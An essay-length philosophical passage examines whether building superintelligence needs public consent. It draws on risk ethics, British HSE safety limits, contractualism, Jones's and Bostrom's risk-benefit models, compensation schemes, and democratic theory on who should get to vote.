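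### Hansson's fair system of risks

Sven Ove Hansson holds that real informed consent includes a veto, but he doesn't think every imposed risk requires consent. In his view, people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but other considerations can override that right. He calls the question of when they do so the "exemption problem". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer is that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits that person.

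For example, Alice exposes Ben to a small risk when she drives through his town, but Ben may drive through hers. Both gain more from living in a society with cars than they lose from the danger. In a complex society, people must also exchange different kinds of risk and benefit. Someone who never drives may accept the danger of traffic in return for deliveries and ambulances. Hansson thinks the system can be required to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. Someone whose illness makes traffic especially dangerous would have a complaint if it did neither.

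The system has to benefit each person exposed, so a large total benefit is not enough. A 90% chance of killing one person means 0.9 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of killing each of a hundred people means 1, so a rule that only minimised expected deaths would favour endangering the single person. Hansson's criterion would instead require explaining what that person gained from the arrangement.

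Superintelligence currently does badly on this test. A subsistence farmer in Malawi would bear the same risk of extinction as a major shareholder in an AI company, but no existing arrangement guarantees her a share of the benefits. She couldn't impose a comparable risk in return, and wouldn't be any safer if she could. The companies could reply that useful technologies usually spread and that cheap medical advice would help her more than it would help the shareholder. They may be right, but the test requires a system that works to her advantage, not just a prediction that she will benefit.

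The developers could come closer to passing the test with a binding plan to share the gains, and with safety measures good enough to make the bargain worthwhile for her. A fair enough arrangement would make the risk acceptable without a vote or anyone's agreement, so Hansson's criterion is a serious rival to the demand for consent as well as a criticism of the developers. Its weakness is that people disagree about what is equitable, and the developers could hardly be the judges of their own proposal.

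### What sets superintelligence apart

Defenders of the consent argument usually say that superintelligence differs from cars because its risks are larger, it can't be reversed or escaped, and only a few people control it. These differences do not all support the same conclusion.

The most obvious difference is size. Many people would rather accept a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies than a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty do, even though the second risk has half the expected deaths. It seems reasonable to be especially cautious about great disasters. But the possible benefits of superintelligence would also reach billions of people, so scale alone need not make the balance of risks and benefits worse than it is for a smaller project. Scale does make mistakes more harmful, which is a reason for better safety measures whether or not anyone consents.

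A society can learn from road deaths, even though each one is irreversible. It can change speed limits, prosecute bad drivers and redesign cars, and the people exposed to the risk can vote for these changes after seeing how the system works. Extinction or a permanent loss of control would end that process, so people would need to have their say beforehand.

Like the risk from superintelligence, some ordinary risks are impossible to avoid entirely. Pedestrians cannot wholly avoid cars, and nobody can avoid polluted air by staying at home. But people can reduce many ordinary risks through their own choices, such as living away from a main road or turning down a dangerous job. No such choice would protect anyone from a superintelligence beyond human control. If people cannot refuse that risk individually, they can refuse it only collectively.

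The clearest reason to involve the public is that some people control a risk that others bear. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes first identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. Most adults have all three roles on the roads. For superintelligence, a few executives, investors and officials decide for everyone. They would share the danger, which gives them a motive for caution, but the driver in Häggström's taxi shared the danger too. Giving the public a say would directly change who decides, whereas safety engineering could reduce the danger and leave the same people in control.

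### A worked comparison with British safety limits

Philosophers rarely say how much risk is too much, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers from work, has to decide. It first published its framework for deciding this in 1988, for nuclear power stations. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the framework to other hazards, and HSE still relies on it.

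The framework divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, except for special reasons. Risks in the middle region are tolerable, which means that society will live with them for the sake of some benefit, provided that those responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable. Most people regard risks in the lowest region as trivial. The unacceptable region begins at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". For both groups, the lowest region covers risks below 1 in a million per year.

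Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing everyone over ten years and that the chance, *p*, is the same in each year. The probability of surviving all ten years is (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.99, which makes *p* about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the limit for the public and about 13 times the risk that British workers in farming and forestry faced in 1999/2000 (1 in 12,984).

| Chance of death over ten years | Approximate chance per year | Compared with the public limit |
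|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 95 | 105 times the limit |
| 2% | 1 in 495 | 20 times |
| 1% | 1 in 995 | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | at the limit |
| 0.001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | one-hundredth of the limit |

Scott Aaronson's 2% "Faust parameter" would be 20 times the limit if the risk were spread over a decade. The result depends on the period chosen. A 1% risk would be 100 times the limit if it all fell in a single year, but only slightly above it, at 1 in 8,000 a year, if averaged over an 80-year life. HSE's practice counts against averaging over a lifetime, because HSE generally expects safeguards however short the exposure, such as a guard on a machine that someone uses for only five minutes.

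These limits apply to each individual separately and don't account for everyone dying at once. HSE's criterion for large accidents limits a single industrial site to a 1-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction is five times as high, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people. If the permitted probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. No safety test could demonstrate a risk that low, so the limit would amount to a permanent ban on superintelligence. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit hazards very different from industrial sites.

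HSE describes all its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense and wrote none of them for superintelligence, but they are still a useful comparison. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, requires companies to reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost". If a chemical company admitted to exposing its neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death, inspectors would not let it carry on while it looked for a solution.

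The comparison supports the safety argument more directly than the consent argument. HSE does not require each neighbour's permission for a plant that meets its limits, and it would not normally permit a plant that exceeded them just because the neighbours agreed. It also makes clear that a risk can be tolerable without everyone accepting it.

Public agreement helped set the limits. HSE based its criterion for large accidents on the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the dangers of these sites, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. On nuclear power, HSE considered only the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks. No legislature has yet made that kind of decision in favour of superintelligence. Someone who accepts HSE's approach could therefore agree that individual consent is unnecessary and still object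 that no political decision has been made.

### If the probability is disputed or much lower

The 1% in the example is an assumption, and experts' estimates differ by large factors. If the risk to each person were below 0.1% over ten years, it would fall within HSE's tolerable region. The developers would then have to show that the benefits justified the risk and that they had made it as low as reasonably practicable.

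Disagreement about the size of a risk does not justify assuming the lowest estimate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes a precautionary approach when there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the evidence is too uncertain to assess the risk properly. A plausible account of how the harm would come about can be good reason, even before any accident has happened. HSE then assumes a credible bad scenario and demands stricter controls when the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. But it also accepts that repeated, thorough searches that find no evidence of a danger may indicate that there is none. Critics of the consent argument can therefore fairly ask its defenders what evidence would reassure them.

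Even when experts confidently estimate that a risk is low, the public may have reason to think it is higher. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Imagine that a company's scientists put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. An outsider trusts them but thinks there is a 1% chance that they have made a basic mistake, in which case the real danger is 10%. For her the risk is about 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the scientists are wrong, so a more precise calculation by the same team would hardly reduce it, though independent checks might.

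*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. It would be abnormal for a careful driver's brakes to fail without warning and cause him to hit someone, because that would need a special explanation, whereas a gun with a million chambers could fire through bad luck alone. People might therefore have a right not to be exposed to the gun's risk but no such right against the driver's, even when the probabilities are equal. For superintelligence, the question becomes whether a catastrophe would be abnormal or would be what we should expect when people build something more capable than themselves that they don't know how to control. That question is easier to debate than a percentage, although nobody has built such a machine, so there is no record of what is normal for one.

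If researchers established that the chance of death was below one in a million a year, the case for consent based on risk would be much weaker. McCarthy would still say that people had a right against the risk, but modest benefits would justify infringing it. The other half of the argument, about imposed change, would remain, since limits on deaths do not account for the loss of work or political power. HSE sometimes receives complaints of this kind about airports and other large developments, where the real objection is that some people gain and others lose. It may then advise that the question belongs in the political and democratic system, not with a safety regulator.

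## What could stand in for the consent of everyone

Giving each of eight billion people a veto could block superintelligence forever, so defenders of the consent argument need a substitute. One candidate is hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to if asked. Another is compensating them for the risk.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) sets out contractualism, an influential account of hypothetical agreement. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. As Endörfer explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025), people may object to a rule only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's large complaint. Killing one person to spare ten million others slight discomfort would therefore be wrong, because that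 person's objection is stronger than any one of theirs. But the objection would fail if every alternative put a much heavier burden on somebody else.

Risk complicates this test, because people could judge a rule either before or after they know how it turned out for them. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He is one of ten million people in that position, each with a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling debris. Under the ex ante version of contractualism, which Frick (2015) defends in *Contractualism and social risk*, Jeb can complain only about his tiny chance of injury. That is a smaller burden than losing air travel, so flying is permissible. Under the ex post version, somebody will almost certainly be severely injured, and that person's complaint counts in full, so flying is wrong unless the victims receive enough compensation.

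Scanlon originally defended the ex post version, as Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and most other contractualists now prefer the ex ante version or a mixture. But Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) that the ex ante version has consequences most contractualists would find very hard to accept.

Jeb can complain even in advance, because he runs a risk and gets nothing for it. The encyclopedia suggests replying that he does benefit from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals, even when this slightly endangers others. That reply is weaker for superintelligence, because someone who wants nothing to do with AI gains from other people's freedom to experiment only if the experiment leaves her own freedom intact.

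The ex post version may not be the stricter safeguard here. Endörfer counts a complaint in full only when it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer the harm. The risks to Jeb and his neighbours are independent, so about ten injuries are likely, and his rule would forbid flights over uncompensated farmers. But everyone shares a 10% risk of extinction, so there is a 90% chance that it harms nobody, and the rule might allow a developer to discount the complaint against it by 90%. Endörfer was writing about routine activities and might reject that result. Both versions also face the difficulty that extinction leaves no future people who could object to it.

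### How much risk the benefits could justify

Anyone applying the ex ante test has to estimate how much risk a person could accept in exchange for the benefits. Two calculations are standard references, although both were designed to find the policy that makes people best off rather than to measure consent.

In the first, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. He calls his risk figures "completely made up", since his aim is to find out which assumptions matter. The most important is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which he represents by γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling.

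If γ is 1, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. If the annual risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, it is best never to start, for either value of γ.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

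| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption immediately | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The arithmetic for γ = 2 explains the pattern. With Jones's other assumptions, the value of the future to a person, measured in years of today's consumption, is

7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.01 + *m* + *g*),

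where *m* is the yearly death rate and *g* is the growth rate. The first term is the value of life with unlimited consumption, and the second is what people lose by having less than that. Without AI the total is 325. Growth of 10% raises it to only about 342, so the gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival is above 325/342, which allows a risk of 4.9%. Halving the death rate as well raises the total to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%. In slides from November 2025, Jones observes that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. People who are already comfortable need more years in which to enjoy what they have.

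*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a separate model, in which the danger builds up as the economy grows. When that model's equivalent of γ is above 1, very little risk is acceptable, however fast AI makes the economy grow. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on AI's medical benefits.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Ex ante contractualists view the risk the same way. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and that counting it as worse could lower all his figures.

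### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now lengthens the average life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

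The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, and it changes greatly with the assumptions. The first row below is Bostrom's headline result, and the others follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% |
| The same, but each year counts 3% less than the year before | 44% |
| The same discount, and life becomes twice as good | 72% |
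| Life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years, with no discount | 33% |
| Life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years, with the 3% discount | 15% |

The more useful question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. In Bostrom's simplest model of delay, the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the present risk of catastrophe, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A present risk of 10% then calls for no delay, 20% for a delay of eight months, and 50% for a little over nine years.

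These delays are short partly because the model exaggerates how many people would die in the near future. It converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Yet Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The choice of death rate matters as much as any assumption about AI, since using 0.8% lengthens the eight-month delay to about 11 years, or somewhat less allowing for the risk of death rising with age.

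Bostrom's more elaborate models include discounting, better quality of life, safety tests and uneven research progress. In many of them the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers would learn most from studying the finished system.

Leaving out future generations also matters. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom as arguing for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he adds that he would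 not endorse its narrow focus on existing people all things considered, but regards it as one component of a more plausible view.

### An illustration: the young and the old

Even if everyone accepted the same facts and cared only about their own survival, they would not all make the same choice. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and waiting ten years cuts the risk to 5%. Anyone who dies during the wait misses the benefits.

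| | Chance of living ten more years | Chance of a safe outcome by waiting | Chance of a safe outcome by launching now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy young adult | 99% | 0.99 × 0.95 = 94% | 90% |
| Seriously ill or very old person | 50% | 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5% | 90% |

The young adult should want to wait and the ill person should not. Waiting is better for anyone with more than a 94.7% chance of living through the decade, since 0.947 × 0.95 is 0.90. In rich countries, most people have a better chance than that until they are about 50. The median age worldwide is a little over 30, so a majority would probably do better by waiting.

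Launching now gives a slightly better average chance of survival. At present death rates, about 7% or 8% of people would die during the ten years, so the average chance of a safe outcome by waiting is about 88%, compared with 90% for launching now. A planner who maximised average survival would launch now, even though informed, self-interested voters would probably choose to wait in a referendum.

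Ex ante contractualism also favours launching now, and by a wider margin. The ill person loses more than 42 percentage points if we wait, while the young adult loses only four if we launch. Since complaints cannot be added together, the ill person's complaint outweighs those of even a million young adults.

A contractualist could resist this by arguing that an illness and a reckless launch are different kinds of threat. The young adult could complain that someone else had put her life at risk, but the ill person could not. Most people accept the risk that speeding ambulances pose to pedestrians, because anyone might need an ambulance someday. The young adult has no such reason to accept an early launch, because she will probably still be healthy if she waits ten years for the safer version.

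Jones also expects poor people to accept larger gambles than rich people, because extra consumption improves their lives more. Bostrom likewise thinks that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed.

But real people would not vote strictly by age and health. Bostrom notes that an old person might favour delay for the sake of a grandchild, and a young person might want to save a parent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people greatly value staying alive. It may also mean that many of them would refuse to stake their remaining time on a 10% gamble.

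### Why a hypothetical agreement does not bind

Suppose careful analysis found a plan that every informed person would accept. In 1973, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the classic objection to relying on such a finding. John Rawls had derived principles of justice from what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned it was valuable, you can't make me sell it at that price on Wednesday.

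Scanlon's theory mostly avoids this objection because he does not claim that anyone has promised anything. He asks what people could reasonably reject in order to find out whether an act is justifiable. A developer could therefore use his test to argue that launching superintelligence would not wrong anyone, but not to claim that people had permitted it.

Bostrom's analogy to a heart patient works because the patient decides whether to have the operation. Developing superintelligence would be more like one surgeon operating on eight billion people at once, many of them healthy. Those people could learn from the calculations what they stand to gain, but not who has the right to decide.

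### Sharing the benefits

Compensation has an advantage over hypothetical consent, because people receive something. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would share the danger from superintelligence, fairness requires that she also share the benefits. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people who bear the risks of somebody else's activities, especially if nobody could compensate them after the harm.

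One argument is that economic growth would make generosity cheap. If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of its output would give every person $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. If it grew only tenfold, the same 5% would provide about $5,300 each.

A binding promise of this kind would partly meet Hansson's fairness test. It would also work as insurance, because nobody knows yet who will profit from superintelligence, and most people would prefer a secure share to a small chance of a fortune.

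But benefit-sharing would compensate people only if all went well. In Jeb's case, it would cost 50 cents each to pay everyone at risk, or $500,000 each to pay only the victims. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to give Jeb 50 cents and then do nothing when he loses an arm. A share in the benefits of superintelligence is neither kind of payment, because only the survivors of a successful launch would receive it. It could still be fair compensation for being put at risk, but it could not compensate anyone for the harm if the launch failed.

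The price might also be too low. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, several times the British figure used earlier. Compensating everyone for a 1% risk would then cost $800 trillion, though poorer people would probably settle for less. For a 10% risk, even unlimited money might not be enough. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2, a person with an average American income should refuse any risk above 7.1% if consumption is the only benefit. Good healthcare for everyone would therefore do more than cash to make the bargain acceptable.

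Cash would be worth most to the poorest people, but someone who accepts a risk of death because her family is hungry has not agreed freely. She would also have to trust that she would be paid. A company or government that controlled a superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to force it to pay, so the arrangement would have to be in place, and some of the money paid, before the launch.

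Better payment terms might solve some of these problems, but using payment in place of permission raises a further objection. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people fire a gun with five of its six chambers loaded at strangers' legs, as long as they fully compensate anyone they hit. The rule would be wrong even if every victim recovered completely, because people have reason to object to being treated that way. He quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's warning that compensation must not become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". The comparison is inexact, since developers of superintelligence have a far better purpose than the gunman. But if they paid everyone without asking, they would still be deciding for other people which risks were worth taking.

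Societies sometimes allow payment to replace an owner's permission. A government that needs land for a railway can take a house from someone who refuses to sell, as long as it pays a fair price. A private developer who demolished the house without permission would be committing a crime, even if he paid the owner more. The first case is acceptable because a public authority made the decision, under laws that the owner can challenge in court. Payment could replace each person's permission for superintelligence in the same way, but only if somebody had the authority to decide on everyone's behalf.

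## Who is affected and who may decide for them

A public authority would need the right to decide about superintelligence for everyone, and in a democracy that right comes from voters. Somebody first has to settle who the voters are. If Americans voted on whether an American company could build superintelligence, Brazilians could object that it would endanger them too. A vote on whether to include Brazilians would not settle this, because somebody would have to decide who could take part in that vote. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius (2004) remarks in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that it gets surprisingly little attention in the classic works on democracy.

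### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

A democracy needs a rule about who its members are before it can decide anything. Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that if a second democratic body chooses that rule, that body needs a membership rule of its own, and so on without end.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) argue in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* that the regress does no harm, because it wrongly assumes that a decision is democratic only if people also chose the voting rules democratically. They imagine a monarch who guarantees everyone a fair and equal say just before handing over power. The people's first decision would be democratic, even though nobody had voted on the rules the monarch set. An electorate therefore needs a good justification, but not an earlier election. A government that wants to leave foreigners out of a decision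 on superintelligence has to defend that choice, and cannot excuse itself by saying that the question of who should vote has no answer.

### Everyone whose interests are at stake

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. But who is affected depends on what is decided. If the United States refused to permit superintelligence, Brazilians would carry on much as before, but if it agreed, their lives might be in danger. Officials have to draw up the list of voters before they know the result. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) restates a solution he first defended in 2007, which is to include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. He accepts that this points towards a single global democracy in which everyone votes on everything. He thinks including too many people would do little harm, because those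 with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out.

A worldwide vote seems much less excessive for superintelligence than for rubbish collection in Oxford, since extinction or a permanent loss of human control would affect every country. Someone who rejects worldwide votes on ordinary laws could still accept one on superintelligence.

Critics reply that having a stake in a decision does not always give someone a right to take part in it. Miller observes that job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment but do not sit on the selection committee. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) repeats Robert Nozick's example of suitors, who get no vote on whom the person they love should marry. People can usually demand that decision-makers consider their interests fairly, rather than a say in the decision. On this view, an American agency that weighed Brazilian lives carefully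 might not need to give any Brazilian a vote.

These examples are poor guides to superintelligence. Someone killed by a superintelligence loses something that was already theirs, unlike a candidate who is turned down for a job. Fair consideration also requires a fair judge, but the government of the country building the superintelligence would have a stake in the decision, because it would expect tax revenue and military power from the project.

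Another response is to limit what anyone may decide. *Defining the demos* (2012) recommends asking which actions are permissible before asking who should choose among them. Miller similarly points out that when a decision affects people who have no part in it, there are three remedies: include those people, shrink the territory where the decision applies, or take the issue off the agenda. Taking superintelligence off the agenda would deny the United States any right to permit it, without giving Brazilians a vote, but somebody would still need the authority to lift the resulting prohibition.

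### Everyone under the law

The all-subjected principle is narrower. Robert Dahl's version, which Miller quotes, would include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association". Being subject to a decision can mean having a legal duty to obey it, or living under a state that can enforce it. A vote gives people some protection against those who hold this power over them.

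Oddly, the principle would give more people a say in stopping superintelligence than in allowing it. An American law permitting construction would require nothing of a farmer in Malawi, so she would have no vote on it, even though the project might kill her. She would have a vote on a worldwide ban, because it would restrict which computer chips she could own.

One way to avoid this is to point out that national laws already apply to people abroad. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) gives the example of states that claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit the state's currency or plan terrorism, wherever they do it. On that basis, nearly everyone is subject to American law. Miller replies that a charge most people will never face doesn't shape their lives in the way that matters.

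A better reply is that the law permits people to build a superintelligence, which would create a new power over the farmer. Whoever controlled the system might be able to enforce their will on her, and so might the system itself if nobody controlled it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one. That fits this case, since the farmer's complaint is about the danger and she would have it even if nobody ever gave her an order.

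### Each nation for itself

The third candidate is national self-government, which leaves decisions to the peoples who already make them together. Goodin rejects its crudest form, which treats any existing community as equally good, because it would have given no democratic reason to extend the vote to women or the working classes. Miller defends the idea more carefully, arguing that democracy works best among people who feel solidarity and can treat one another as political equals, and that it needs a fairly stable membership. Existing states often meet those conditions, but a world electorate might not.

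*Proximity Principle, Adieu* argues that voting with one's neighbours made sense because neighbours had frequent, deep and wide-ranging dealings with one another. Before Commodore Perry's ships arrived in 1853, for instance, almost nothing Japan's rulers did affected people abroad. Once distant strangers affect each other in the same ways neighbours do, they have the same reason to vote together.

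The principle of national self-government may count against the country that builds superintelligence. If every people has a right to govern itself, then a foreign project that could end Brazil's self-government threatens that right. A consistent nationalist should therefore want each country to have a veto over such projects.

*Who Should Decide?* argues that no single principle settles all such cases. It considers an Italian living in Britain who in 2016 could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the American presidential election. The election arguably affected that person more, but exclusion from the referendum seemed more unfair. This is partly because Britain could easily have let its long-term European residents vote, whereas it would have been impractical for the United States to let the whole world vote.

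A world vote on superintelligence would be very hard to hold, but a government that cannot ask everyone affected can still refrain from permitting it. The difficulty is a better excuse for not asking everyone affected by a US presidential election, because the United States has to choose a president on a fixed date.

### People who are easy to leave out

Most people live in countries without frontier AI companies. About 4% of people live in the United States and about 17% in China, so nearly four in five live elsewhere. A few of the other governments, such as those of Taiwan and the Netherlands, have some leverage because companies there make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, but others, such as Malawi's, have none.

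Nearly 30% of humanity is under 18. Goodin thinks parents can represent their children tolerably well, because they know them and want them to flourish. Some theorists would give parents extra votes to cast for their children, and Goodin suspects grandparents would be more impartial. But a seriously ill mother may want superintelligence launched early when her healthy daughter has good reason to want it delayed.

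Goodin calls people who do not yet exist "ontologically disenfranchised", and personal guardians would represent them badly. If someone has two children and every descendant does the same, the tenth generation, about 300 years away, will have 1,024 members. (Goodin prints 256, which is the figure for eight generations.) Nobody can care about a thousand strangers as they do about two children. He therefore prefers to rely on legal duties towards future people, which a Commissioner for the Future could enforce. A majority might ignore or abolish the commissioner, but he thinks that would be undemocratic.

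Goodin also holds that one generation may not bind the next, which has an equal right to make its own laws. The next generation could not undo a decision to build a superintelligence that escaped human control, though it could repeal a ban. On his reasoning, everyone alive might lack the authority to accept a serious risk of that outcome, even by unanimous vote.

### Four voting rules and one set of opinions

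Suppose the world has 1,000 people in three countries, and only one country, Arden, can build superintelligence. Building it is currently prohibited everywhere. Each person names the earliest date at which they would lift the prohibition, and would also accept any later date.

| Country | Now | In 10 years | In 30 years | Never | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 22 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 40 |
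| Borland | 200 | 240 | 150 | 70 | 660 |
| Corvia | 40 | 80 | 120 | 60 | 300 |
| World | 262 | 330 | 275 | 133 | 1,000 |

If a majority in the country that would build superintelligence decides, Arden may start now, because 22 of its 40 people agree. If a world majority decides, construction must wait ten years, because only 262 people accept an immediate start but 592 accept a start in ten years. If a majority in every country must agree, construction must wait 30 years, because only 120 of Corvia's 300 people accept a start in ten years but 240 accept one in 30. If everyone must agree, the prohibition never ends, because 133 people always refuse.

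Arden's rule lets 22 people decide for 1,000. These proportions are realistic, since a bare majority of Americans would be about 2% of humanity. The rule would not necessarily bring superintelligence soonest, because people in the country building it might be more cautious than everyone else. But if several countries could build it, the most permissive one would determine when it arrives for everyone.

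The world vote gives each person equal weight, but it would not help Corvia. If only Arden and Borland voted, 472 of their 700 people would accept ten years, so the date would be the same. Miller warns that adding a minority to an electorate does not guarantee that the result will move in its favour. A country-by-country rule protects Corvia, but it would protect a country of three people just as strongly, so two of them could delay the date for the whole world.

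Goodin notes that supermajorities seem suitable for "big decisions" such as amending a constitution. In this example, a two-thirds majority of the world would wait 30 years, and Borland could not form such a majority alone. Of the rules considered, a two-thirds rule is perhaps the best compromise between giving every person equal weight and protecting minorities.

The effect of requiring unanimity also depends on the starting point. If construction could go ahead unless everyone agreed to stop it, each of the 262 people who want it now could veto any delay, and the rule would lead to the earliest launch instead of none.

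### Whether an elected government can consent for its people

If a fairly elected American government permitted superintelligence, that would not mean each American had actually consented. Some voted for the losing side, and others chose the winners because of taxes or immigration.

Even when a vote concerns a single issue, the majority's agreement does not mean that each person has agreed. *Who Should Decide?* describes a neighbourhood referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify the streets. One resident could vote but doesn't, and the scheme passes. Intuitively, her chance to vote does not oblige her to pay. According to the chapter, it is mostly a metaphor to say that outvoted people keep their autonomy by taking part, though taking part does express their equal status.

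Yet elected governments make laws without every citizen's consent, and most people think they have the right to. A more plausible view is that elections authorise representatives to decide, within limits. An elected government's permission could then adequately substitute for the consent of its own citizens, particularly if superintelligence had been a central campaign issue and the legislature had voted on it openly.

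It could not substitute for the consent of anyone else. In discussing the European Union, Goodin argues that a people who hand power to a larger body still govern themselves if that body answers to their wishes as well as those of other peoples. Brazilians have handed no power to the American government, and it does not answer to them. American nuclear weapons already pose this problem. Voters choose the president, who alone can order a nuclear attack, but it would be absurd to say that the people the missiles would hit had consented through him.

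### Equality and expertise

David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to command. His argument applies to a government that claims its advisers understand superintelligence better than any electorate. He also argues that any test for choosing wise rulers would be open to reasonable suspicion of bias. The distinction between knowledge and authority limits voters too, since an American majority could be right about superintelligence and still have no authority over Brazilians.

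Thomas Christiano bases democracy on what he calls public equality. As Rost summarises it, institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. A committee of scientists might weigh everyone's interests equally in private, but outsiders could not tell, whereas anyone can see whether they have an equal vote. If Americans voted on a question that Brazilians' survival depended on, Brazilians could see that they did not have an equal vote.

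Christiano links an equal vote to a roughly equal stake in the decision, so his theory does not require a world vote on most American laws. But everyone has a roughly equal stake in avoiding extinction. Rost adds that people might be unable to tell whether a far more capable authority was treating them as equals. If so, the decision to create a superintelligence could be the last one whose fairness people can check for themselves.

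### Whether democracy judges existential risk well

People with the right to decide can still decide badly, and this matters more when the decision carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, want ordinary citizens to help judge which of these risks are worth taking. They criticise an influential approach that counts failing to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be a catastrophe, and a permanent ban on superintelligence might be one too. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. The approach draws partly on transhumanism, which favours using technology to move beyond present human limits. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist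 association, 90% were men.

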